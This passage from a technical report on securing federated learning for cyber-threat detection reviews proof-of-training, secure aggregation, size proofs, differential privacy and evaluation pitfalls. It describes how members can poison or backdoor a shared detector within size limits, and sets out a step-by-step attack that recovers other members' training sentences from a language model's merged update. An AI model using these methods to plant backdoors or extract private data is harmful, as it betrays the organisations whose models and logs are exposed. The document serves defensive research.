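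A network could require members to train on protected machines at a cloud provider, which the members could not physically access. The logs would leave the member's building, although encrypted, and all members would depend on the provider and the machines' manufacturer. For a group of banks, attestation is probably still the most practical evidence of training, because few dishonest employees could carry out a physical attack. It is much weaker against a state or a well-equipped criminal group.

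### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training needs no trusted hardware. The member first publishes a commitment to its logs, a short code that fixes the data without revealing them. It then trains the model and writes every calculation as an equation:

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,\nabla L(W_t;B_t)$$

Here $W_t$ is the set of weights after step $t$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B_t$ is the batch of examples and $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss on that batch. The proof shows that all these equations hold for some data matching the commitment, that the first weights are those of the global model and that the last ones are the update. A false proof has only a negligible chance of passing. The calculations use whole numbers or fixed-point decimals, so the check doesn't need to allow for differences between machines.

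The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues tested their system, Kaizen, on an image classifier with 10 million weights. Each training step on 16 images took 15 minutes to prove. At that speed, one pass through the bank's 60,000 log entries would take 39 days to prove. The finished proof was only 1.63 megabytes and took 130 milliseconds to check, however long the training had been.

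Other designs are much faster. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports proving a step in less than a second for an eight-layer network, also with 10 million weights, and batches of 64 examples. At that speed, the bank would need about 16 minutes to prove one pass, which fits into a half-hour round. The two results aren't directly comparable. Kaizen's image classifier uses each weight many times per image, so it has far more calculations to prove, and Kaizen also combines all the steps into one short proof. The CELEST detector is smaller and simpler than either network, so proving its training may be feasible. The models of the US national laboratories, with up to 70 billion weights, are thousands of times larger than anything in these tests.

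The proof also has to cover the random choices made during training, because Goldwasser and colleagues hid one of their backdoors in those choices. Even with genuine random numbers, a member could train many times and send whichever result suited it. To prevent this, the network can generate the random numbers jointly after the member has committed to its data.

### Honest training on dishonest logs

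Suppose the bank commits to 60,000 log entries, 250 of which record an attacker's traffic but are labelled benign. It runs the agreed program on all of them, and the resulting update makes the detector miss that attacker. A zero-knowledge proof would be valid, because the bank did what it claimed. The bank would also pass attestation and an ideal version of proof-of-learning.

The bank could also invent the logs, since a commitment fixes a generated entry just as firmly as a recorded one. Or it could leave out every trace of one malware family, so that each remaining entry was real and correctly labelled but the selection was biased. Some designs rely even more heavily on members' own statements. Zhuang and Yang choose participants partly by members' descriptions of their industry and systems. They assume that everyone follows the protocol and say that their model isn't suitable where members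 actively poison it.

Sensors that sign their logs could narrow this gap. A firewall or network monitor would number and sign each log entry as it recorded it. The training program would accept only signed entries, and a missing number would show that someone had removed one. This would make it much harder to invent logs afterwards or delete them unnoticed. But a member that controls the network can still send staged traffic past the sensor, and so can an outsider, as in the attack on home security gateways. The signatures also don't cover the labels, because an analyst or another program adds them later.

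An outside auditor can check the labels by picking entries at random, after the bank has committed to its data, and comparing them with the original records. If 250 of 60,000 entries are bad, a sample of 300 has a 71 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 1,000 about 98 per cent. The auditor still has to recognise the bad entry, which is difficult if the attack is new. To find omissions, the auditor also needs access to the full logs, not just the entries the bank selected for training.

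Such an audit takes days of expert work, so a network that trains every half-hour could run one only occasionally. Occasional audits would still deter a member that has signed its updates and commitments, because the auditor could compare an old commitment with the stored logs months later and the member couldn't deny having made it. Members would have to keep their logs, and data protection rules may limit how long they can. A clean-label attack, which needs no false labels, could pass even a thorough audit.

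## Can models be checked when nobody may look at them?

A network can check a few properties of a hidden update, such as whether its size is within a set limit. But a patient attacker can stay within such limits, and most checks for subtler harm require someone to see the update or a combination of updates that includes it.

### What an update gives away

Members have good reason to hide their updates, because training leaves traces of the logs in the weights. In the first layer of a detector like CELEST's, each unit multiplies every feature $x_j$ of a log entry by a weight $w_j$, then adds up the products and a constant $b$ to get a total $z$. If a member trains on a single entry, the gradients of the loss $L$ are

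$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x_j,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

Dividing the gradient for the weight by the gradient for the constant gives $x_j$. If the gradients are 0.06 and 0.02, the feature's value was 3. Anyone who sees the update can repeat this for every feature and recover the whole entry. When a member trains on many entries, the gradients from those entries add up, and the division gives only a mixture of their values.

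Attackers have become much better at separating such mixtures. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the photographs in batches of up to 128 from a single round by observing honest training. They also tested their attacks on tabular data, which is closer to security logs.

*TIGER* (2026) distinguishes a curious server, which follows the protocol but analyses what it receives, from a malicious one, which alters the model it sends out so that members' updates reveal more. If a server sends one member a specially crafted model, members can catch it by comparing hashes of the models they received, as *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) points out.

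A fellow member can also be the spy. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, recovered other members' sentences word for word from the merged update of a language model. The attacker works as follows:

1. It subtracts one global model from the next to get the merged update, and removes its own contribution.
2. It works out which words occur in the other members' texts.
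3. It assembles candidate sentences from those words, guided by the update and by what the language model considers fluent.
4. It calculates the gradient that each candidate would have produced and checks whether the merged update contains it.
5. It subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences and searches what is left.

In one test, four members each trained on 32 short film reviews. The attacker recovered 51 of the 128 sentences on the first pass and 100 after repeated subtraction, with no false recoveries. With 512 sentences in the update, the attacker still recovered 41 to 43 per cent, whether they came from four members or 64. The attacker recovered every sentence in a test on emails of up to 48 tokens (words or parts of words). The paper's headline figure of 80.2 per cent is the highest recovery rate from updates with up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension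 (the number of values it uses to represent each token). For updates in that range, earlier attacks recovered no sentence exactly.

The attack works best on one family of language models, and recovery falls towards zero as the merged update covers more text. With emails of up to 96 tokens, a third of the sentences the attacker accepted were wrong. Adding random noise to the updates stopped exact recovery at every noise level tested, but limiting the size of updates had no effect.

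The training procedure may matter too. According to *Federated Art Chase* (2026), the change in the global model reveals the members' exact combined gradient if each member takes one ordinary training step at the same learning rate, but not if they take several. Yet Shrikanth and colleagues found the same recovery in 20 settings with different numbers of steps and learning rates.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

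Secure aggregation hides each update from the server but lets it learn the sum. In the earlier example, the bank, the hospital and the university changed one weight by −0.10, +0.20 and +0.70. Multiplied by their shares of the data, these changes become −0.06, +0.06 and +0.07, or −6, 6 and 7 in hundredths.

Each pair of members secretly agrees on a random number from 0 to 999. One member adds it and the other subtracts it. All arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, as a clock does at 12.

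| Member | Value | Mask shared by bank and hospital | Mask shared by bank and university | Mask shared by hospital and university | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | −6 | +412 | +158 | – | 564 |
| Hospital | 6 | −412 | – | +735 | 329 |
| University | 7 | – | −158 | −735 | 114 |

The numbers sent add up to 1,007, which wraps around to 7. The global weight therefore rises by 0.07, just as it would without masks. The server learns nothing about the hospital from the number 329, because the random masks made every value from 0 to 999 equally likely. If a member drops out, its masks no longer cancel, so practical protocols let the remaining members reconstruct them.

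The masks protect a small network less than a large one. If the bank and the university pool their values, they can subtract them from the sum to get the hospital's. Bell and colleagues give the usual minimum as 100 to 10,000 participants per sum, far more than a typical security network has. The masks also don't protect against the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, which needs only the merged update.

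Masking disables most of the checks. Once masked, a poisoned value of −19 looks as random as any other, so the server can't take a median, run Krum or test a local model on clean data. Signatures and attestation still work, and members can still test the global model, but DTrust could no longer trace an alarm to a member.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

A member can prove that its update stays within a size limit without revealing the update. In Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, the design replaces each masked number with a commitment, which fixes the number but keeps it secret:

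$$C_i=g^{w_i}h^{r_i},\qquad \prod_i C_i=g^{\sum_i w_i}\,h^{\sum_i r_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the value from member $i$, $r_i$ is its mask, and $g$ and $h$ are public numbers in a system where nobody can feasibly recover a large exponent. When the server multiplies the commitments, it adds the values together and the masks together in the exponents. If the masks cancel, only $g^{\sum w_i}$ remains, and the server can find the sum because it lies in a small range.

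Each member attaches a zero-knowledge proof that its values are within the limit. To limit the total length of an update, the member has to prove that both the individual weights and the sum of their squares are in range. Otherwise a huge value could wrap around and pass for a small one, as 1,007 became 7.

In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the members verify one another's proofs. Each member splits its update and proof into shares and gives one to every other member. A few shares reveal nothing, but together the members can check the proof and add up the accepted updates. The check can be any calculation on a single update with public settings, so it could compare the update with a reference update that the server publishes. It could not be Krum, which compares members' private updates with one another.

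The table compares these systems with the two versions of ACORN. Sending 262,000 weights without any protection takes about 0.7 megabytes.

| System | Who checks | If a proof fails | Main assumption | Data sent per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Server | The round has to start again | The server checks honestly | 51 MB for 262,000 weights |
| EIFFeL | Other members, supervised by the server | The update is left out | Fewer than a third of members are malicious | 94 MB for 10,000 weights and 100 members |
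| ACORN-detect | Server | The round stops | Members have reliable keys for one another | 1.03 MB for 262,000 weights |
| ACORN-robust | Server, helped by members | The update is left out | The server follows the protocol | 1.35 MB for 262,000 weights |

ACORN needs much less data than RoFL because a member makes one 256-bit commitment to all its weights instead of one commitment for each weight. The ACORN figures are for 1,000 members, up to 5 per cent of whom may be malicious. If a third may be malicious, ACORN-robust needs 14 megabytes.

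A small network could run any of these systems. In the RoFL trials, one round for a text model with 818,000 weights, slightly more than the CELEST detector has, took 1,114 seconds, compared with 881 for secure aggregation alone. That is short enough to fit into a half-hour round. EIFFeL's overhead rises with the number of members, the number of malicious members it must withstand and the number of weights. Scaling from the figure in the table suggests that in a ten-member network guarding against one attacker, each member would send very roughly 140 megabytes per round for the CELEST detector. EIFFeL's exact guarantee requires at least seven members to tolerate one attacker and at least ten to tolerate two.

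RoFL's speed depends on checking only a random sample of weights, which the server chooses after the members have committed to them. Lycklama and colleagues estimate that the same round would take about 90 minutes without sampling. They assume that a harmful update breaks the limit in at least 0.5 per cent of its weights, or 3,750 weights in the CELEST detector. If an attacker made an enormous change to a single weight, the sample would probably miss it. The researchers can't rule out such an attack, though they think it would have to be very sophisticated.

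### What a size limit lets through

Lycklama and colleagues also tested what an attacker can do within the limit. They trained image classifiers with 30 or 40 participants per round, one of them malicious. Some attacks targeted common images, such as an ordinary handwritten 7 that the attacker wanted the model to read as a 1. Others targeted rare ones, such as a 7 with a bar through it.

Without a limit on the size of updates, one oversized update could plant the backdoor. A suitable limit prevented this. It also kept the success rate of the attack on common images below 10 per cent when the attacker took part in every round, because honest members kept correcting the model. But few honest members had examples of the rare images, so the attack on those reached 50 per cent success after 75 rounds on the digits and 500 rounds on a set of photographs. With CELEST's half-hour rounds, that would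 take about a day and a half for the digits and ten days for the photographs.

Training on mislabelled rare examples also worked, so the attacker didn't need to manipulate its update. It could even make common images rare by adding an artificial trigger to them.

Lycklama and colleagues consider such persistent attacks unlikely in phone networks, but a member of a security network takes part in every round. The limit also fails to protect rare targets, such as a malware family that only one organisation has seen. Size proofs are worth having against crude sabotage, but they would not stop a member from slowly teaching the detector to ignore the member's own malware.

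### Comparing encrypted updates

Some systems look for suspicious updates by calculating with encrypted numbers. Additive encryption lets a server add values it can't read. Cosine similarity is harder to calculate because the server has to multiply hidden values. *SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems, ShieldFL and PBFL, that calculate cosine similarity using encryption with two "trapdoors", or ways to decrypt.

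Splitting the power to decrypt between two parties works only if they don't collude. Lycklama and colleagues report that organisations have struggled to set up such arrangements, even with an outside non-profit as the second party.

SecureDyn-FL itself, published in January 2026, is a system for detecting attacks on internet-connected devices. Members encrypt their updates with a form of additive encryption, and an audit follows their behaviour over time. The audit sorts updates into overlapping bell-shaped clusters and measures how unusual each one is by its Mahalanobis distance:

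$$d_M(g)=\sqrt{(g-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(g-\mu)}$$

In this formula, $g$ is the update, $\mu$ is the centre of the cluster, and $\Sigma$ describes how much updates in the cluster vary in each direction. A deviation of 2 counts as 1 in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, but as 20 where it is 0.1. The formula therefore allows an honest member to differ widely in ways that are normal for the network.

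Members also keep part of the model for themselves, which helps when their data are uneven. On N-BaIoT, a public collection of traffic from infected devices, Soomro and colleagues report accuracy of up to 99.01 per cent and an F1 score of about 0.99. In some of their trials, half the members were malicious.

Those figures depend on favourable assumptions. The paper assumes that the server may be curious but follows the protocol, and that malicious members don't collude with one another or with the server. It also excludes sophisticated adaptive attacks, which is hard to reconcile with its claim to detect "stealthy and adaptive" poisoning. An attacker who tailored updates to the audit, as in the attacks on Krum and the median, might do much better.

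Encryption may also hide less than members expect. A comparison is useful only if someone can read the result, and a high similarity score between two banks' models could reveal that the same criminals had targeted both banks, even if the models' weights stayed secret.

### Testing blends of several models

Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023), in *FLShield*, have members test mixtures of local models, so that no validator sees anyone's model on its own. For small networks, they suggest making one blend for each member:

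$$E_i=G+(1-\tau)\,u_i+\tau\,\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}s_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert u_i\rVert}{\lVert u_j\rVert}\,u_j}{\sum_{j\neq i}s_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert u_i\rVert}{\lVert u_j\rVert}}$$

Here $G$ is the previous global model, $u_i$ is the update from member $i$, $s_{ij}$ is its similarity to the update from member $j$, and $\tau$ is the share that comes from other members. If $\tau$ is 0.4, the hospital's blend is 60 per cent its own update and 40 per cent a mixture made up mostly of similar updates. Large networks can instead sort the updates into clusters and average each cluster. This takes less work but is more likely to mix good and bad updates in a small group.

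Validators then measure how much each blend reduces the loss on each class of data, compared with the previous global model. Each blend is ranked by its result on its worst class, so one that reduces the loss by 0.02 on benign traffic and 0.05 on Mirai but raises it by 0.40 on data theft scores −0.40. The server keeps the members who contributed to the better half of the blends and filters out validators' results that look falsified.

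This scoring suits threat detection better than overall accuracy does, but only if the classes are narrow enough. If the detector only separates benign from malicious traffic, missing one malware family would barely change the score for the malicious class. Validators also need examples of that family. If the server keeps only half the blends, a network of ten honest members could lose useful contributions.

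FLShield protects each member's updates from the other members, but the basic version assumes an honest server. Kabir and colleagues describe an extension that hides the updates from a curious server by having two parties calculate jointly. Kabir and colleagues also tried to reconstruct training images from FLShield's blends and failed. However, Shrikanth and colleagues have since recovered text from an average of many members' updates, and a blend is also an average. The newer attacks have not shown that FLShield's blends leak, but they make its 2023 privacy tests much less reassuring.

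### Noise that hides, protects and confuses

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one contribution by adding random noise to the training. Camalan and Celiktas, in *A Deployment-Oriented Privacy-Preserving CTI Framework*, apply it to threat intelligence with five simulated organisations. They protect each member's whole contribution, using the standard definition:

$$P[M(D_1)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D_2)\in S]+\delta$$

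$M$ is the training procedure, $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the network's data with and without one member, and $S$ is any set of possible results. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. Camalan and Celiktas set the remaining term, $\delta$, to 0.00001.

The definition also limits how much one member can change the model. Suppose that without the hospital, the finished detector would have a 5 per cent chance of flagging a new kind of ransomware. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 for the whole training, the hospital can raise that chance to at most about 14 per cent, however many examples it has. The same limit applies to a poisoner, who could raise the detector's chance of missing a known malware family from 1 per cent to at most about 2.7 per cent. Increasing $\varepsilon$ to 3 would let the hospital raise the chance of flagging the ransomware to as much as 95 per cent, but it would also let the poisoner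 raise the chance of missing the known malware to about 20 per cent.

A network can instead protect individual log entries. This leaves more influence to a member with hundreds of ransomware samples, but also to one with hundreds of mislabelled entries.

The noise matters most for rare attacks. Suppose each update has a maximum length of 1, and the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each weight's sum. If ten members all raise a weight by 1, the sum is 10 and the noise hardly matters, but if only the hospital raises it, the sum is 1 and the noise is about as large as the signal. Soomro and colleagues also note that noise often reduces accuracy when data are imbalanced, as security data usually are.

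Whether noise interferes with the checks depends on when it is added. If the server adds it after checking the updates, the checks work normally, but the server has access to the updates without noise. If each member instead adds the same amount of noise before sending an update for the CELEST detector, the noise across its 750,000 weights has a length of about 866. An honest update of length 1 then has a total length of about 866.0 when it arrives, and one 19 times as long has a total length of about 866.2. That difference is smaller than the random variation in the length of the noise. Comparing directions doesn't help either, because any two noisy updates would be almost at right angles.

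A size limit would have to allow for the noise, so a malicious member could leave it out and use the whole allowance for poison. Secure aggregation lets each member add only part of the noise, but the limit must still allow for that part.

Fewer rounds reduce the total privacy loss. Camalan and Celiktas argue that organisations would realistically share models once a day or once a week, and use a single round as their baseline. Such infrequent sharing might suit slow-changing threats, but a weekly exchange would do little against malware that changes its server every 30 minutes.

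### Who may see what

No technique can fully check members' updates while keeping them fully secret, so the members have to agree on who may see the updates and when. The table lists four possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sees single updates | Checks available | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to an operator | The operator | All comparisons and tests | The operator reconstructs logs or learns who faces which attacker |
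| Blends for validators | The operator, unless two parties share the calculation | Tests of each blend by class | Narrow backdoors pass, and blends may leak |
| Hidden, with proofs | Nobody | Size limits and tests of the global model | Slow poisoning, with no way to find the culprit |
| Hidden, but opened after an alarm | An auditor, for the disputed rounds | Size limits at first, then all comparisons and tests | False alarms expose honest members |

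An independent operator is probably the best choice for ten banks that already trust a common body, such as an industry association. Masks would hide relatively little in such a small group and would rule out the most useful checks. The contract should forbid the operator from reconstructing data or sharing comparisons between members, and should set a date for deleting the updates. The members need similar obligations, because they too can attack the merged model. A contract can't stop an intruder who breaks into the operator's server, so the operator should keep only the updates it needs for investigations.

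Rival companies or states may not accept any operator. Each member could hide its updates, prove the size of each one and sign a commitment to it. If DTrust or another test of the global model then raised an alarm, every member would have to give an auditor its updates for the suspicious rounds. The commitments would prevent members from substituting harmless updates. The auditor could then look for the cause by leaving out one member at a time.

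The contract would also have to specify how long members keep their updates, what happens if a member claims to have lost its copy, and what evidence justifies opening the updates. Without an evidence requirement, a member could raise false alarms to expose its rivals' updates to the auditor.

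## How strong is the evidence that these checks work on threat data?

Researchers have shown in simulations that several checks stop simple attacks on security data. They haven't yet shown that any check works among separate organisations, or against an attacker who designs its updates to evade it.

### The studies side by side

The table compares the tests on security data from the earlier sections. PoCQ is missing because its researchers tested it on medical images.

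| Study | Data | Simulated members | Split | Attacks | Did attackers adapt to the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ongun and colleagues, CELEST | Web logs from two universities, with malware traffic added | 30, made from subnets of the two universities | Uneven: only some members had the attacked pattern | False labels, scaled updates | No |
| Arikkat and colleagues, SeCTIS | CIC-Darknet2020 (Tor and VPN traffic) | 10, from one collection | Even | False labels, colluding validators | No |
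| Phan and colleagues, PenTiDef | CIC-IDS2018 and Edge-IIoTset | 20, from one collection at a time | Even and uneven | False labels, scaled updates, backdoors, generated data, attacks designed for Krum and the median | Left for future work |
| Soomro and colleagues, SecureDyn-FL | N-BaIoT and TON_IoT | 20, from one collection at a time | Even and uneven | False labels, scaled updates, identical poisoned updates | Excluded from the study |
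| Venčkauskas and colleagues | TREC07p email | 10, from one collection | Nine equal files and a smaller one | Every label swapped | No |

Mrabet's test of TrustFed-CTI also relied on simulated organisations and simple attacks.

CELEST has the most realistic data, but its 30 members are less independent than 30 separate organizations would be. The researchers divided the traffic of two universities into 15 members each, with every member covering several subnets. Members from the same university share an IT department and many users. Their ordinary traffic is therefore probably more alike than that of a bank and a hospital, which makes an outlier easier for a check to spot.

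The other studies split a single dataset among the members. N-BaIoT contains traffic from nine household devices infected in a laboratory. Soomro and colleagues divided a reduced version of it among 20 members, so there were more members than devices, and most members had only 1,000 entries.

Splitting the data evenly among members, as in SeCTIS, favours any check that compares members. Uneven splits are a harder test, but researchers usually create them by randomly giving each member a lopsided mix of classes. One member may get mostly port scans and another mostly benign traffic, but all the benign traffic still comes from the same laboratory. In real networks, benign traffic also differs between organisations, and changing the mix of classes doesn't reproduce this.

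Attacks are also far too common in these collections. They make up 57 per cent of the CIC-IDS2018 data that Phan and colleagues used and 47 per cent of the reduced N-BaIoT, whereas botnet traffic makes up only 2.2 per cent of CTU-13. With so many attacks, many honest members have examples that counteract an attacker's false labels, which makes them "helpers" in CELEST's terms. SeCTIS has the opposite problem, because its data covers VPN use, which isn't an attack.

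Some of the reported results are also weaker than the headline figures suggest. SecureDyn-FL's best accuracy, 99.01 per cent, comes from a test that used one kind of attack and gave half the members only benign traffic. In another test on uneven data, with half the members trying to damage the model in general, accuracy was 96.7 per cent but the F1 score was only 0.84. Soomro and colleagues also claim that SecureDyn-FL learns faster than four rival systems, but they drew the rivals' learning curves themselves, working back from the final accuracies in the rivals' papers, so the curves can't show how fast those systems learned.

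### Faults in the datasets

Even a well-designed test can give misleading results if the labels are wrong. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Gints Engelen, Vera Rimmer and Wouter Joosen examined CIC-IDS2017, a popular collection of simulated attacks on an office network. They found faults in how its makers had generated the traffic, grouped packets into connections, calculated the features and assigned the labels. The software often ended a connection too early and recorded the remaining packets as a separate one. Some connections were labelled as attacks although the attack had failed to send anything harmful. The researchers rebuilt or relabelled more than 20 per cent of the traffic records.

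In *Error Prevalence in NIDS Datasets* (2022), Lisa Liu, Engelen and colleagues found similar errors in its successor, CIC-IDS2018, one of the two datasets used to test PenTiDef. PenTiDef's leads over older methods were often only one or two percentage points, and errors on this scale could easily hide or create a lead that small.

Soomro and colleagues used a much older collection, KDD Cup 1999, to measure how well SecureDyn-FL's audit recognises malicious members. Mahbod Tavallaee and colleagues showed in 2009 that about 78 per cent of the collection's training records and 75 per cent of its test records were duplicates. A detector can score well on such data by learning a few very common records.

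These faults affect tests of the checks as well as tests of detectors. If a software error leaves a distinctive mark on every attack record, any honest member can train the model to recognise that mark within a few rounds. Poisoning then seems to do little harm, and the check appears to cause a recovery that would have happened without it. Wrong labels can make a member that labels its traffic correctly look like an attacker.

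CELEST avoids part of this problem because its benign traffic is real, but the malware traffic in its poisoning tests came from sandboxes, which are isolated computers for running malware safely. A detector could learn some peculiarity of the sandbox instead of the malware's behaviour. The live trial suggests this didn't happen much, since the detector also found malicious sites that nobody had planted, but it didn't include poisoning.

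Studies often use the same public datasets. *Securing federated learning* (Krishna and Anusha K, 2026) reviewed 15 studies, nine of which used at least one of five public datasets: CIC-IDS2017, NSL-KDD (a cleaned-up version of KDD Cup 1999), N-BaIoT, TON_IoT and Edge-IIoTset. The review is short and compares published scores without rerunning the systems. It found few large tests under realistic conditions and little standardised benchmarking, which fits the table above.

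### Common mistakes in testing

In *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (2023), Momin Ahmad Khan, Virat Shejwalkar and colleagues reviewed how 50 papers had tested their defences against poisoning. They found that the choice of data can determine the result. For example, they retested FedRecover, which repairs a poisoned model from stored updates. It worked well on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two sets of small, simple images that its designers had used. It did poorly on CIFAR-10, which is harder, and on FEMNIST, a collection of handwriting divided by writer.

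FEMNIST is the closer parallel to a security network because its data is naturally divided by writer. Handwriting differs from writer to writer, much as traffic differs between organisations. None of the checks in the table has been tested in a comparable way on security data from many separate sources.

Daniel Arp, Erwin Quiring and colleagues looked at machine learning in security more broadly in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022). They checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. The mistakes include using unrepresentative data, labeling data wrongly, testing only in the laboratory and assuming attackers are too weak. In one example, they found that a simple rule based on the number of packets did at least as well as a well-known neural-network detector on recorded Mirai malware traffic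 that had been used to test the detector.

That result matters for N-BaIoT, which also contains Mirai traffic from a laboratory. If a simple rule can detect the attacks, a high score after poisoning may only show that the task was easy. A study can rule this out by reporting a simple detector's score on the same data and how far poisoning lowers the score when there is no check.

### Eight defences on pictures of clothing

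The studies in the table use different data and attacks, so their results can't show which check is best. Researchers have made broader comparisons on image data. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PCDM*, tested eight methods for detecting poisoned updates against seven attacks. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories, and simulated 100 members, 20 of which took part in each round.

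The defences worked well against label flipping, moderately well against images with added noise, and poorly against images from generative models. MCD, which periodically checks how each member's weights are distributed, did best against noise and an older type of generated image, but it failed against the researchers' own attack. The researchers have an interest in making the defences look weak because the attack is theirs.

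The comparison is useful mainly as a warning. If a defence misses generated data in a simple image task, its designers should test it against generated traffic before claiming that it protects a threat detector. Success against label flipping is much weaker evidence of protection, because false labels were the easiest attack to detect in this comparison. Yet label flipping is the only manipulation of training data used to test CELEST and SeCTIS.

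The attacks also did little damage on Fashion-MNIST. With no defence, 30 per cent of members malicious and data evenly distributed, the strongest attack lowered accuracy from 88.0 to 84.2 per cent. The same attack lowered it from 55.7 to 37.3 per cent on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 categories. Results from Fashion-MNIST alone would therefore suggest that the network hardly needs a defence.

Sun and colleagues also tested several merging rules with a larger model. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-100. SignGuard filters updates by their direction and size, and LASA filters them separately for each model layer.

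| Merging rule | No attackers | 10% attackers | 30% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 65.99 | 63.59 | 55.26 |
| Multi-Krum | 52.66 | 52.38 | 50.68 |
| SignGuard | 63.64 | 61.73 | 56.83 |
| LASA | 63.96 | 63.23 | 61.15 |

Multi-Krum lost only two points to the attack, but it started 13 points below the plain mean, so the network would have done better with no defence even when 30 per cent of members were malicious. LASA scored two points lower than the plain mean without an attack and almost six points higher under the heaviest one. Its loss of less than three points hardly supports Sun and colleagues' description of their attack as a substantial threat to all the rules they tested.

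None of these tests shows whether a check would stop a member from hiding one malware family. The tests differ from a threat-intelligence network in three ways: the attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy, the image categories were equally common, and fewer than half the members took part in each round.

The way Sun and colleagues score the detection methods also hides an important cost:

$$\text{score}=100\times\left[0.6\,r+0.4\,(1-f)\right]$$

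Here $r$ is the share of malicious members the method catches, and $f$ is the share of honest members it wrongly flags. A method that flagged everyone would score 60, while a far more useful one that caught 30 per cent of malicious members and flagged only 5 per cent of honest ones would score 56. The score also does not account for how many members are malicious.

### When most alarms are false

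Suppose 2 of 100 members are malicious, and a check catches 95 per cent of malicious members but also flags 5 per cent of honest ones. This check would score 95 out of 100 on the formula above. On average, it flags 1.9 malicious members and 4.9 honest ones per round, so only 28 per cent of the flagged members are malicious.

In general, the share of flagged members that are malicious is

$$\frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

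where $\pi$ is the share of all members that are malicious. With one malicious member in a network of ten, the same check would be right 68 per cent of the time. With none, every alarm is false, and a vetted consortium of banks would probably be in that position most of the time.

False alarms add up because the check runs in every round. If they were independent, an honest member would have about an 8 per cent chance (0.95<sup>50</sup>) of getting through 50 rounds without one. At CELEST's pace of one round every half-hour, 50 rounds take 25 hours. A network that expelled members at the first alarm would therefore lose about 90 of its 98 honest members in that time.

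If we again assume that errors are independent, a network that expelled members only after three consecutive alarms would lose an average of about 0.6 honest members over the same 50 rounds. A member that sent detectable poison every time would still have an 86 per cent chance of being expelled after the first three rounds. But real errors are unlikely to be independent. A check flags an honest hospital because its data are unusual, and they will probably still be unusual half an hour later, so the hospital could easily collect three alarms in a row. An attacker could also avoid expulsion by behaving well in every third round.

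People also cannot investigate every alarm, because the check in the example would raise 6.8 per round, or about 330 a day. Even a network of ten honest members would have 24 false alarms a day.

An automatic check can therefore reasonably set an update aside for one round, but it shouldn't expel the member that sent it. Expulsion needs separate evidence, such as a signed commitment that doesn't match the member's stored update, or an investigation that traces a specific failure to that member. PoCQ already reserves permanent removal for provable violations.

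If a network did want to exclude members automatically, it would need a far lower error rate. To give an honest member a 95 per cent chance of getting through 50 rounds without being flagged, the check could wrongly flag only about 0.1 per cent of honest updates. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is this low, researchers would have to run the check on about 3,000 independent honest updates without an error. PenTiDef's tests had 20 members and ten rounds, so a run with eight attackers contained only 120 honest updates. Even if the check flagged none of them, its true error rate could still be 2.5 per cent.

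### What a convincing test would look like

A convincing test would need at least ten organisations that run their own networks and label their own logs, preferably from several sectors. They wouldn't have to risk their real defences. Each could store its logs for six months and then repeat the training on its own computers, so that the researchers could run the same period with different checks and different attackers. The logs would stay with the members, as they do in normal operation. The test could work as follows:

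1. The researchers use the first two months to set every threshold, and don't change the thresholds afterwards.
2. They run the remaining four months in order with no attackers, and count how often the check flags each honest member.
3. They repeat the run with a malware family that appears at only one honest member, and that no member had in the first two months. They record whether the check keeps that member's updates and how long the other members take to recognise the malware.
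4. A separate team takes control of one member, and later of two. It knows the check's code and thresholds, receives every global model and can choose when to attack. Its goal is to hide one malware family without lowering overall performance.
5. The researchers repeat each run without the check, using the plain mean.

Chronological order matters because a random split puts entries from the same attack into both the training and test data. The detector then only has to recognise an attack it was trained on. A random split also lets researchers set thresholds using data from the future.

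The third and fourth steps have to use the same settings. A strict check may stop the attackers in the fourth step only because it rejects everything unusual, which the third step would show. A lenient check could do well in the third step but miss the attackers in the fourth. Reporting only one of the two results would hide the tradeoff the network has to make.

Giving the attackers full knowledge of the check is fair because a member of the network would know most of it anyway. It also avoids a common problem in the studies above, which tested checks against attacks designed for other defences. PenTiDef, for example, was tested on updates designed to fool Krum and the median, but not to resemble honest updates in the internal layer it examines.

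Researchers should report the share of honest updates that the check rejected and list every honest organisation it would have excluded at any point, because an average could hide the fact that all the errors affected the network's only hospital. For detection, they should report PR-AUC for each malware family and the number of false alarms per day at the setting members would use. They should also repeat the runs with different random starting points, because a lead of one percentage point may be due to chance.

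Testing with ten organisations would still leave considerable uncertainty. With half-hour rounds, they would produce 480 updates a day and 3,000 within a week, but the number of organisations matters more than the number of updates because each organisation's updates resemble one another. If the check excluded none of ten honest organisations during the test, the true risk of it excluding another honest organisation could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 30 organisations, the limit would fall to about 10 per cent.

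CELEST's live trial on two real networks comes closest to this design. A natural next step would be to include a hostile member, but in a trial with only two members, the attacker would control half the federated network.
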